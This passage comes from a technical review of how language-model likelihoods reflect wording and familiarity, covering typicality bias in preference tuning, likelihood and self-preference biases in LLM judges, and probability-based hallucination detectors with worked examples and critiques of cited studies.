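All four likelihood scores put the English model ahead by 4 to 8 points, but the two models were level when they wrote their own answers. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from wording, not knowledge. The written test is a weak check, because only exact matches with the reference answer counted as correct and both models failed two-thirds of the questions. Janeiro and colleagues also found gaps between two English models, one of them trained on text that had been translated into Spanish and back. That comparison removes the difference in language, although the two rounds of translation may have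 lost some facts.

Janeiro and colleagues next replaced each right answer with whichever paraphrase the model found most likely, and left the wrong answers unchanged. Accuracy on ARC rose by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 points for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller gain of 5 to 8 points.) They say this confirms that many apparent errors come from mismatched wording. But choosing the best of several wordings for one option can only raise its score, and giving the wrong answers the same advantage lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. Both results show how much wording can affect a model's choice, but they don't establish how much the model knows.

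The proposed method, ParaEval, scores each option by the likeliest of up to six wordings. This reduced the gaps between models trained on the same text to less than one percentage point. However, ParaEval doesn't add up the wordings' likelihoods, so in the Australian example it would still choose "Sydney", because 0.40 is more than 0.35.

### Typicality bias

Preference tuning can strengthen the effect of familiar wording if raters reward it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. They split the reward into a part for real quality and a part for how likely the reference model finds the text:

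$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typical wording. We can put this reward into the formula for the ideally tuned model, which multiplies $P_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log P_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $P_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

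If $\alpha$ is positive, tuning raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above one, which shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones.

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative likelihoods. A request to name a US state has 50 correct answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that asking directly kept producing a few of them, such as California and Texas. The higher likelihood of "California" is no evidence that it is a better answer than "Wyoming".

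Sharpening raises every probability to the same power, so on its own it can't change which of two exact texts is the more likely answer to a question, though it can change which meaning is more likely. The table shows the four Australian replies under different powers, assuming that raters see no difference in quality.

| Reply | Power of 1 | Power of 2 | Power of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
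| Canberra | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| It's Sydney | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Both replies naming Canberra | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Both replies naming Sydney | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Raising the probabilities of the four texts to the power of 3 keeps them in the same order but makes Sydney the more likely answer overall, because sharpening reduces the share of the answer whose probability is split more evenly between its texts.

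The ranking of answers to different questions by probability can also change. Suppose one question has two possible answers at 0.50 each, while another has a leading answer at 0.45 and 55 others at 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves the first question's answers at 0.50 but raises the second question's leading answer to 0.97.

Sharpening also makes the reference model's mistakes harder to correct. If the reference model is twice as likely to produce a false stock phrase as the true answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the true answer becomes the more likely one once 52% of raters would prefer it on quality alone. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the required share rises to 60%.

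The best evidence that raters have this bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether an answer's likelihood under a base model predicted which one raters found more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Raters would find an answer that was one standard deviation more likely per token more helpful about 59% of the time.

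The pairs were matched on correctness but not on other qualities. A likelier answer may also be clearer or more coherent, which raters have good reason to reward, so the estimate probably includes some effect of real quality. In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the likelier one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. Those pairs weren't matched on correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the datasets.

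The size of the exponent is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their lower estimate would give an exponent of 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for a hundred-token answer. Even the smaller exponent matters, because the log-probabilities of long texts differ so much. Being one standard deviation more likely per token would multiply an answer's odds by $1.42^{10}$, or about 33.

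Sharpening can also occur without preference data. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that adding more examples to supervised fine-tuning made a model's stories less varied. Some models instead produce more variety than the human text they should match, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

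### Models as judges

Language models often label preference data. If they give familiar wording higher scores, typicality bias can enter the labels even when no human rates the answers.

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood bias as a model judge's tendency to rate likely texts higher, and unlikely texts lower, than people do. The paper measures this bias as the rank correlation between a text's log-probability and the gap between the model's score and the human score, with zero meaning no bias. For sentences written from database entries, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. For grammar corrections, it was 0.43 and 0.21, respectively.

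The bias was stronger for relevance to the input (0.43 for GPT-3.5) than for fluency (0.26). This makes sense because likely text is often fluent, but likelihood is a weaker sign of whether text covers the right facts. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3.5's likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's instead, and the GPT-3.5 figures therefore measure its preference for text to which Llama assigns high likelihood. Adding eight strongly biased cases with human scores to the prompt reduced the bias in most tests and often brought the judge closer to human raters.

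Familiarity could also explain why judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Most of the open models chose low-perplexity answers more often than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. Wataoka and colleagues infer that judges favour their own answers because they prefer familiar text, and a model's own writing is usually familiar to it. However, they had no perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

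Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check whether answers met specific requirements. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to the judges, the ratio was 0.94 for following instructions, 1.03 for medical answers and 1.48 for code. The last two were significantly above 1, though the medical difference is tiny.

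For code, self-preference persisted even among such similar outputs, where it should nearly disappear if familiarity were the whole cause. Perhaps a model that misunderstands a problem makes the same mistake when it checks the solution. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found a preference that familiarity doesn't fully explain. At the same difference in perplexity, a judge chose an English answer more readily when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

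All these studies examined finished models, so they can't show whether tuning caused the preference for familiar text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from their base versions through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

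Training made the models' stories more predictable. Under a base model from the other family, the average negative log-probability per token fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo 2's stories and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. Nearly all of this drop came with supervised fine-tuning. DPO didn't extend it, although each family's own tuned model assigned the DPO stories even higher probability. In these families, then, preference data doesn't seem to be the main reason that the writing is predictable to models from outside the family.

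The judges changed much less. When asked which story was better, no trained judge was as much as one percentage point more likely than its base version to choose the more predictable story, after allowing for length. With only ten prompts, the data can't exclude a somewhat larger change. The upper 95% bound is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differ most. Asking for the "more creative" story worked less well, because no trained judge reliably chose the original over a scrambled copy, and one picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

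This result qualifies the two studies from 2024 but doesn't refute them. Fully trained judges may still favour likely text more than people do, but we shouldn't assume that tuning caused this. OLMo 2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so some of the preference may come from pretraining. A model's likelihoods for texts and its verdicts as a judge also come from different prompts, and tuning can shift one without the other. The experiment covers only short stories and small models, and it doesn't test self-preference because no judge was given stories from its own model family.

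Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for unpredictable stories would look the same as a preference for stories from later stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove this problem by making one Zephyr model write less predictable stories, but several of those stories contradicted themselves. In blind readings of eight pairs, the two authors preferred the more predictable story six times. A judge that favours likely text may therefore sometimes be right, since some text is unlikely because it makes no sense.

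### Word overlap with the training data

If familiarity came mainly from having seen the same words before, we could measure it by counting those words in the training text. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* for RedPajama-INCITE, a pair of open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They indexed the models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training text and counted how often it contained sequences of one to five tokens from each question, and shorter sequences from each answer. They then tested whether the counts helped detect wrong answers.

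An answer's average log-probability was the best single predictor of correctness. Counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on open questions but showed no relation to correctness on CoQA, where the answer is usually a phrase from a supplied passage. Very common answers were often wrong, and the researchers attribute this to memorised or formulaic text.

The table shows how accurately simple classifiers separated the 7-billion-parameter model's right answers from its wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers in the last column also use the counts and the question's log-probability.

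| Questions | Log-probability with one threshold | Log-probability in a decision tree | Tree with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are within the variation between runs. The gain on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, is larger, but much of it may have little to do with knowledge. Instead of an answer, the model sometimes wrote "Q:", the marker that introduced each question in the prompt, and the counts made these cases easy to spot. One such reply was meaningless but had a fairly high likelihood, with an average token probability of about 0.68, because it fitted the format.

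Exact word counts also capture only part of what makes a text familiar. About 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions never occur in the training text, yet the model could process them. So the weak results suggest that verbatim overlap adds little to log-probability, but familiarity in general may still have a larger effect.

### Tests that separate truth from familiarity

A direct way to test whether a score depends on a claim or on its wording is to change one and keep the other fixed. Paraphrasing a claim doesn't change whether it is true, so a score that measures truth should barely change. Implicit rewards failed such a test badly when the paraphrases used new words. By contrast, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that estimates built from calibrated word probabilities stayed mostly stable under ordinary rewording,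 but not when the evidence was moved to a different place in the prompt.

Translation is a harder version of the same test. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used nearly 49,000 true and false statements, each translated into all eight languages in the study. The log-probability of a statement separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.73 in English, 0.55 in Hindi and 0.56 in Thai. The facts were the same, so the score depends heavily on the language. But this test can't isolate wording completely, because a model may also be worse at Hindi or fail to connect a Hindi sentence with what it learned in English.

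To cancel the effect of wording, Srey and colleagues score the same statement $y$ twice, after a prompt that announces a factual statement and after one that announces a non-factual statement:

$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{factual}) - \log P(y \mid \text{non-factual})$$

An odd phrase that lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. More generally, the model's estimate under each prompt contains an error, and only the difference between the two errors affects the result. Srey and colleagues prove that if both errors have the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the assumed share of true statements is right, the calibration error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,/\,(2\sqrt{2})$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. This bound approaches zero as $\rho$ approaches 1.

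This contrast raised AUROC to 0.78 in English, but AUROC reached only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. The much lower ECE in those two languages, about 0.06 against 0.16 in English, is misleading because the Brier score in Hindi was 0.248, barely better than the 0.250 that would result from giving every statement a score of 0.5. The method also can't cancel the effect of wording that merely sounds factual, since such wording is more likely after one prompt than after the other.

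Pairs that differ in one fact, like some of those in RM-Bench, change whether a sentence is true while keeping nearly all of its wording. When "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is compared with the same sentence about Sydney, the likelihood of the words before the name cancels out, but "Sydney" still has the advantage of being the more common word. A second pair in which Sydney is the right answer helps to remove this advantage. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.30 after "The capital of Australia is", and 0.80 and 0.02 after "The largest city in Australia is". "Sydney" is then 1.7 times as likely as "Canberra" in the first case and 40 times as likely in the second. If only the familiarity of the names mattered, the two ratios would be about equal. The 24-fold difference means that the model's probabilities contain information about which city is the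 capital, even though its likeliest answer is wrong.

Paraphrasing or translating a claim can't expose a falsehood that people repeat in many wordings and languages, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Pairs of statements that differ in one fact can reveal the error, but only if their writer knows the truth and includes cases where common belief is wrong.

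## Hallucination detectors that read the model's probabilities

A hallucination detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Many detectors calculate this score from the model's own probabilities, so they need no outside source of facts. Because a plain likelihood depends so much on wording, researchers have tried several other ways to use the same probabilities. Most of these researchers count any wrong answer as a hallucination, so AUROC here measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones.

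### How the detectors compute a score

*Perplexity* is the inverse of the length-normalised likelihood. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in a reply of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Bigr)$$

and a higher value means that the model found the reply harder to predict. *Lowest token probability* keeps only the smallest $p_t$, so that one doubtful name or date can't disappear in an average.

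*Token entropy* also takes account of tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads out. A detector can average it over the reply or take its highest value.

*Semantic entropy* applies the same formula to meanings. Like semantic confidence, it groups sampled replies by meaning, and it uses each group's share of the samples in place of a token's probability. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, describe the usual way of grouping, in which an entailment model checks whether one reply implies another, and two replies belong together if each implies the other.

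The table shows these four scores for the invented model from the Australian example. Its first token is "Sydney" with probability 0.40, "Canberra" with probability 0.35, or "It's" with probability 0.25, and "It's" leads to "Canberra" with probability 0.80.

| Reply | Perplexity | Lowest token probability | Average token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2.50 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
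| Canberra | 2.86 | 0.35 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| It's Canberra | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| It's Sydney | 4.47 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

"It's Canberra" is the safest reply by perplexity, but it is riskier than "Sydney" by lowest token probability, because "It's" was an unlikely way to begin. "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney" have the same token entropy, which doesn't depend on which token the model chose. Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so all four replies get the same score. That score, 0.69, is almost the highest possible with two meanings. It correctly indicates that the model is unsure, but it doesn't help a reader choose between the cities.

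Each score relies on a different assumption about errors. Perplexity is useful if wrong answers are worded less predictably than right ones, and lowest token probability is useful if an error contains at least one token to which the model gave a low probability. Token entropy will catch an error if the model had several plausible continuations while writing it. Semantic entropy will catch it if the model's wrong answers change from one attempt to the next. A detector can treat a low P(True) as a warning, which works if the model can recognise its own mistakes.

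*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) distinguishes confabulations, which are fluent errors that vary arbitrarily even when the prompt stays the same, from misconceptions that a model has learned from its training text and may repeat every time. The assumption behind semantic entropy suits confabulations. If the Australian model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 as its first token, that wrong answer would look very safe on all four scores in the table, and only P(True) could still detect the error.

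Detectors with the same name can also differ in their arithmetic. In a worked example, Vipulanandan and colleagues asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States, and five replies were "Saudi Arabia". The model gave that text a probability of 0.58. Their version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of all ten replies, so it counts the 0.58 five times and gives "Saudi Arabia" 89% of the total. Counting replies instead would give it 50%, and the answer would look much less certain.

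### Ten samples with one meaning

Preference tuning could make semantic entropy fail by concentrating probability on fewer answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu measured how often this happens by having Qwen3 14B, a tuned model, answer each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times. When Liu grouped replies that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, all ten replies fell into one group for 40% of the questions. The figure was 79% when Liu instead compared the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

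If all ten replies to a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on such questions is exactly 0.5. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the questions with a single group under the first method. On the remaining questions the two were close, at 0.587 for token entropy and 0.572 for semantic entropy. Over the whole test, token entropy scored 0.599 and semantic entropy 0.548, although semantic entropy took about 11 times as much computation. Token entropy is the better choice here, but an AUROC of about 0.6 is still weak.

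Liu also counted groups for several models at different stages of training, using the character-pair method and the first 200 questions.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| The same after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| The same after DPO as well (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
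| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| The same after supervised fine-tuning (Tülu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| The same after DPO and RLVR as well (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO causes more of the loss of variety than supervised fine-tuning does, but the evidence is thin. In the Mistral family, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. In Tülu 3, the last stages slightly increased the number of groups, and only one question in 200 had a single group. The data better support Liu's other conclusion, that the effect depends on the training recipe. Qwen3 had by far the largest drop, but its developers have not published a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the drop can't be traced to a stage.

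Liu also argues that tuning removes variety between replies but leaves much of the token entropy in place, which would explain why token entropy still works. In the Mistral family, however, average token entropy fell by 34%, from 1.175 in the base model to 0.776 in the DPO version, while the average number of groups fell by only 14%.

The headline percentages also depend on reply length, which Liu capped at 40 tokens in the main test. In a smaller test with 50 questions, the share of questions whose replies all fell into one group was 32% with that cap, 10% with a cap of 100 tokens and 8% with a cap of 200. Replies under the 40-token cap averaged 27 words, about as many as fit in 40 tokens, so the cap probably cut many of them off before they could differ.

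The grouping method matters as much. Grouping by character pairs produced a single group for 28.5% of 200 questions, while three entailment models did so for only 6% to 9% of the same questions. The 79% from embeddings may be too high. In a test on Mistral, two embedding models both produced a single group for most questions, but their group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This suggests that at least one of them is a poor measure of whether a question's answers share one meaning, although Liu treats the result as independent confirmation.

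### Errors made with certainty

Some confident errors come from ignorance or from falsehoods in the training text. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model can answer correctly. They asked Mistral, Llama and Gemma models two sets of factual questions directly and identified those that each model consistently got right. They then asked the same questions in differently worded prompts and collected the wrong answers.

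A model's errors fall into four kinds, depending on whether it knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one it gives. Simhi and colleagues use the term "certainty misalignment" for errors in which the model knows the right answer but is certain of the wrong one. For example, a model might always answer "Canberra" when asked directly for Australia's capital, but answer "Sydney" with a probability of 0.95 when the question is put in another form. A detector based on likelihood would accept "Sydney" because its probability is high.

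To check that they had correctly identified what the model knew, they adjusted its internal activations to steer it towards true answers. This should help only if the model already knows the answer. It removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, and less than 8% of the errors on the others.

High-certainty errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly occurred at rates of 9% to 43%. These errors persisted across prompts more than other errors did. They occurred in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, so preference tuning isn't necessary to produce them. Base models can make these errors and still be semantically well calibrated on average.

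The rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would induce errors, and the number of "certain" errors depends on where they set the threshold. They also counted any answer that differed from the reference as wrong. Existing methods of reducing hallucinations, which may look good on average, did disproportionately badly on these "certain" errors. A classifier trained specifically on them did 1% to 5% better than the general methods.

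### Why tuned models sometimes do better

Vipulanandan and colleagues report that when models answered in short phrases, semantic entropy detected errors with higher AUROC overall in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and smaller models on trivia, reading comprehension, search queries and mathematical word problems. If tuning makes samples more alike, we might expect semantic entropy to work better in base models instead.

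The two findings don't directly conflict, because *The Alignment Tax* compares how varied the base and tuned models' replies are but reports no AUROC for the base models. More varied replies don't necessarily make hallucinations easier to detect. Ten replies from the base version of Qwen3 14B fell into more than nine groups on average, with an average semantic entropy of 2.16 out of a possible 2.30. A detector would rate nearly every question as uncertain, which is almost as uninformative as rating them all as certain.

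The format of the answers probably explains much of the base models' disadvantage. Vipulanandan and colleagues asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and gave no worked examples. They note that base models tend to drift into incoherent text in this setting, so replies that begin with the same right answer may end up in different groups. Nakkiran and colleagues gave worked examples to the base models they found to be well calibrated.

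The choice of questions probably matters too. TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, which are the errors a model is most likely to repeat. Semantic entropy does much better with tuned models on more ordinary questions. Li, Dai and Li measured an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 on TriviaQA for the instruction-tuned versions of three open models. The tuned Mistral model that Liu tested also rarely repeated itself, and its answers all fell into a single group for only 1% of questions. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.64 even on TruthfulQA when that model wrote up to 200 tokens.

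None of this establishes that tuning improves detection. Vipulanandan and colleagues chart their comparison but don't test the difference statistically, and their base and tuned Mistral models come from different releases. A fair test would give both versions worked examples, use the same questions and grading for each, and limit the answers to similar lengths.

### Comparison with probes and other methods

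In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared probability-based scores with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden representations whether its answer is right. They computed the token scores only on the part of each reply that answers the question, such as the name of a city, so surrounding words couldn't dilute them. The table gives AUROC for the base model Llama 3 8B.

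| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.559 | 0.499 | 0.521 | 0.533 |
| Average token probability | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.603 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.603 | 0.577 |
| Lowest token logit | 0.854 | 0.709 | 0.613 | 0.565 |
| Probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |

The probe did best on all four datasets, but it had the advantage of learning from up to 2,000 labelled answers from the same dataset it was tested on, while the other scores used no labels. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that a similar classifier works well on data like its training data and poorly on other data.

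The logit, the raw number behind each probability, did surprisingly well on PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. It scored 0.854, compared with 0.610 for the probability. Turning logits into probabilities keeps the differences between tokens but discards the logits' overall level, so the gap suggests that this level carries information about correctness that no detector based on probabilities can use. The overall level helped much less on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, and not at all on Natural Questions.

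P(True) performed close to chance here, though base models without worked examples in the prompt are a hard setting for it. It can also fail after tuning. In *The Alignment Tax*, the tuned Qwen3 14B labeled about 90% of its TruthfulQA answers as true, and P(True) had an AUROC of 0.427, so wrong answers tended to get slightly higher values than right ones. Models tend to accept answers presented as their own, which may contribute to this.

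A probe's prediction may depend little on the question. When Luo and colleagues removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, some of the probe's predictions changed a lot and others hardly at all. The stable predictions were more common for obscure subjects and for questions that the model often got wrong. When a prediction is stable, the probe must rely on features of the answer itself, which could include how familiar it is. Two methods that treat stable and unstable cases differently improved on the ordinary probe, and the better one raised AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.702 to 0.791.

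Such comparisons are hard to generalise from because each study chooses its own models, prompts and sampling settings. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran 16 detectors under one procedure in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 17 datasets covering question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code, software tool use and several languages. They ran all the experiments on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and some on larger models.

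In the study, how well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model. Confidence that the model stated in words was especially variable. Access to hidden representations raised the best performance a detector could reach, but didn't reliably improve on methods that use only probabilities or text. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will beat perplexity on a new task, or that the best detector for one model will be the best for another. Collecting the evidence, such as extra samples, also often took more computation than any other part of detection. A single-pass score such as token entropy may therefore be the sensible choice even where a detector that needs more computation is slightly more accurate.

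### Training a model to vary its answers

Detectors usually leave the model unchanged, but Li, Dai and Li changed the model to make semantic entropy work better. They had noticed that when Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a wrong answer on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, all ten of its sampled answers were identical about 12% of the time.

The first method is supervised fine-tuning on several differently worded correct answers to each question. The second is DPO, with a set of varied answers as the chosen response and a set of near-identical answers as the rejected response. All the answers in both sets are correct, so the preference is only for variety. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families.

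| Additional training | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.683 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.708 |
| Fine-tuning on varied answers | 0.794 | 0.736 | 0.717 |
| Fine-tuning on varied answers, then DPO | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.727 |

Training a model to reword right answers can also help to expose wrong ones. Li, Dai and Li found that after such training, all replies varied more in wording, but their meanings diverged mainly when the model was wrong. A plausible explanation is that a model that has learned the answer can reach it from many different openings, whereas otherwise each opening may lead to a different answer.

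The full method raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which wasn't designed to increase variety, produced about half of that gain. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that training on right answers improves how confidence ranks them. The other half is better evidence that variety helps, and it also shows that DPO doesn't have to make hallucinations harder to detect, since the effect depends on what the preference pairs reward.

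Fine-tuning changes the model's answers as well as its scores, so each row of the table tests the detector on a somewhat different set of errors. If training corrected some of the consistent errors, AUROC could rise even if the remaining errors were no easier to detect. Comparing only questions that a model gets wrong both before and after training would separate the two effects.

### Answer length as a hidden signal

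These detectors often appear to work best in mathematics. On 500 problems from GSM8K, Liu found that the highest token entropy in a solution had an AUROC of 0.724, compared with about 0.6 for average token entropy on TruthfulQA. Wrong solutions had 49% higher average entropy than right ones. Qwen3 14B solved 84.4% of all the problems and 93.2% of the half with the lowest entropy.

Liu then tried the number of tokens in the solution as a detector. Its AUROC was 0.849, and accuracy was 96.0% on the half of the problems with the shortest solutions. Adding entropy to length improved AUROC by only 0.002, so entropy, like length, may mainly have been a sign of difficulty.

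The detector can still help a user decide which answers to check by warning that a problem is hard. But a high AUROC doesn't by itself show that the model's probabilities respond to mistakes, because they may respond instead to features of the question that anyone could measure without them.

Some scores depend on answer length by construction. Suppose each token has a 5% chance of being an unusual, low-probability word choice, whether or not the answer is right. A ten-token answer then has a 40% chance of containing at least one such token, and a fifty-token answer has a 92% chance. A detector that uses the lowest token probability would therefore rate most long answers as risky. If long answers are also wrong more often, the detector will look good mostly because its score tracks length.

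Averaging avoids this problem but dilutes the effect of a single wrong name. Reporting the AUROC of length alone next to that of the detector would show readers how much the detector adds. Liu acknowledges more openly than most that entropy's main advantage is that it can be used on more than one kind of task. Even that advantage is uncertain, because on 200 TruthfulQA questions, entropy added no statistically significant information to length (p = 0.38).

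### Errors in automatic grading

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels marking which answers are right. Few studies have the budget for people to check thousands of answers, so most rely on word matching or another model's judgement. In *The Alignment Tax*, word matching labelled 25.9% of Qwen3 14B's answers as right, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters labelled 54.6% as right. The AUROC of token entropy was 0.571 with the word-matching labels and 0.599 with the Llama labels.

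That Llama judge agreed with labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77% of the clear cases. If its mistakes were random and equally common for right and wrong answers, they would pull every AUROC towards 0.5, and a measured value of 0.599 would correspond to a true value of about 0.68.

Grading mistakes that depend on an answer's length or wording can make a useless detector look useful. Suppose a model writes 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 30 of each are right. Length doesn't predict correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects ten of the right long answers because they don't closely match the short reference, 20 short answers and 30 long ones will be labeled wrong. Length will then have an AUROC of 0.60, about the same as token entropy on TruthfulQA.

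Semantic entropy can have a similar problem when the grader and the detector use the same kind of tool. Li, Dai and Li count an answer as right if it matches the reference exactly or if an entailment model classifies it as implied by the reference. The reference "Canberra" doesn't imply "Canberra, a planned city between Sydney and Melbourne", so the grader could mark that answer wrong even though it's right. For the same reason, the detector's entailment model could put the replies "Canberra" and the longer version in separate groups, which raises semantic entropy. The detector would then seem to have caught an error, although the extra detail caused both results. Training a model to word its answers in more ways could make this more common, so it may account for some of the measured improvement.

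OpenHalDet makes detectors easier to compare by having GPT-4o mini grade every task using the reference answers, but the grader's mistakes affect every detector's results. GPT-4o mini also grades the code tasks, which could be checked more reliably by running the code.

The benchmark excludes refusals, as do Luo and colleagues. This is reasonable because a refusal isn't a false statement. But if tuning teaches a model to decline the questions it is least sure of, the errors that are easiest to detect will disappear from its test, while they will remain in the test of a base model that guesses. The tuned model could then have a lower AUROC even though it gives users fewer wrong answers.

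## What happens when other systems rely on these scores

Using a high likelihood as evidence that an answer is correct assumes that the new case resembles the cases used to test the score. This assumption matters most when another system acts on the score and no person looks at the answer. Some systems only read the score, for example to decide whether to search for documents. Others train the model to raise it, which can change how the score relates to correctness.

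### Deciding when to look something up

Models often answer better when a system first retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, but retrieval takes time and costs money. Xie and colleagues used the confidence of Qwen3 4B to decide when to retrieve. The model first answered a TriviaQA question from memory, and they scored the answer with their form of P(True). If the score fell below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five documents and the model answered again. The system then kept whichever answer had the higher score.

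| Version of Qwen3 4B | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of the gain from always retrieving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 51% |
| Starting model | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 60% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 | 42% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 | 95% |

Retrieving for a random 58% of questions would recover about 58% of the available gain, so the fine-tuned model's 95% is much better than random choice. The starting model's scores also did much better than random, recovering half the gain with a quarter of the retrievals.

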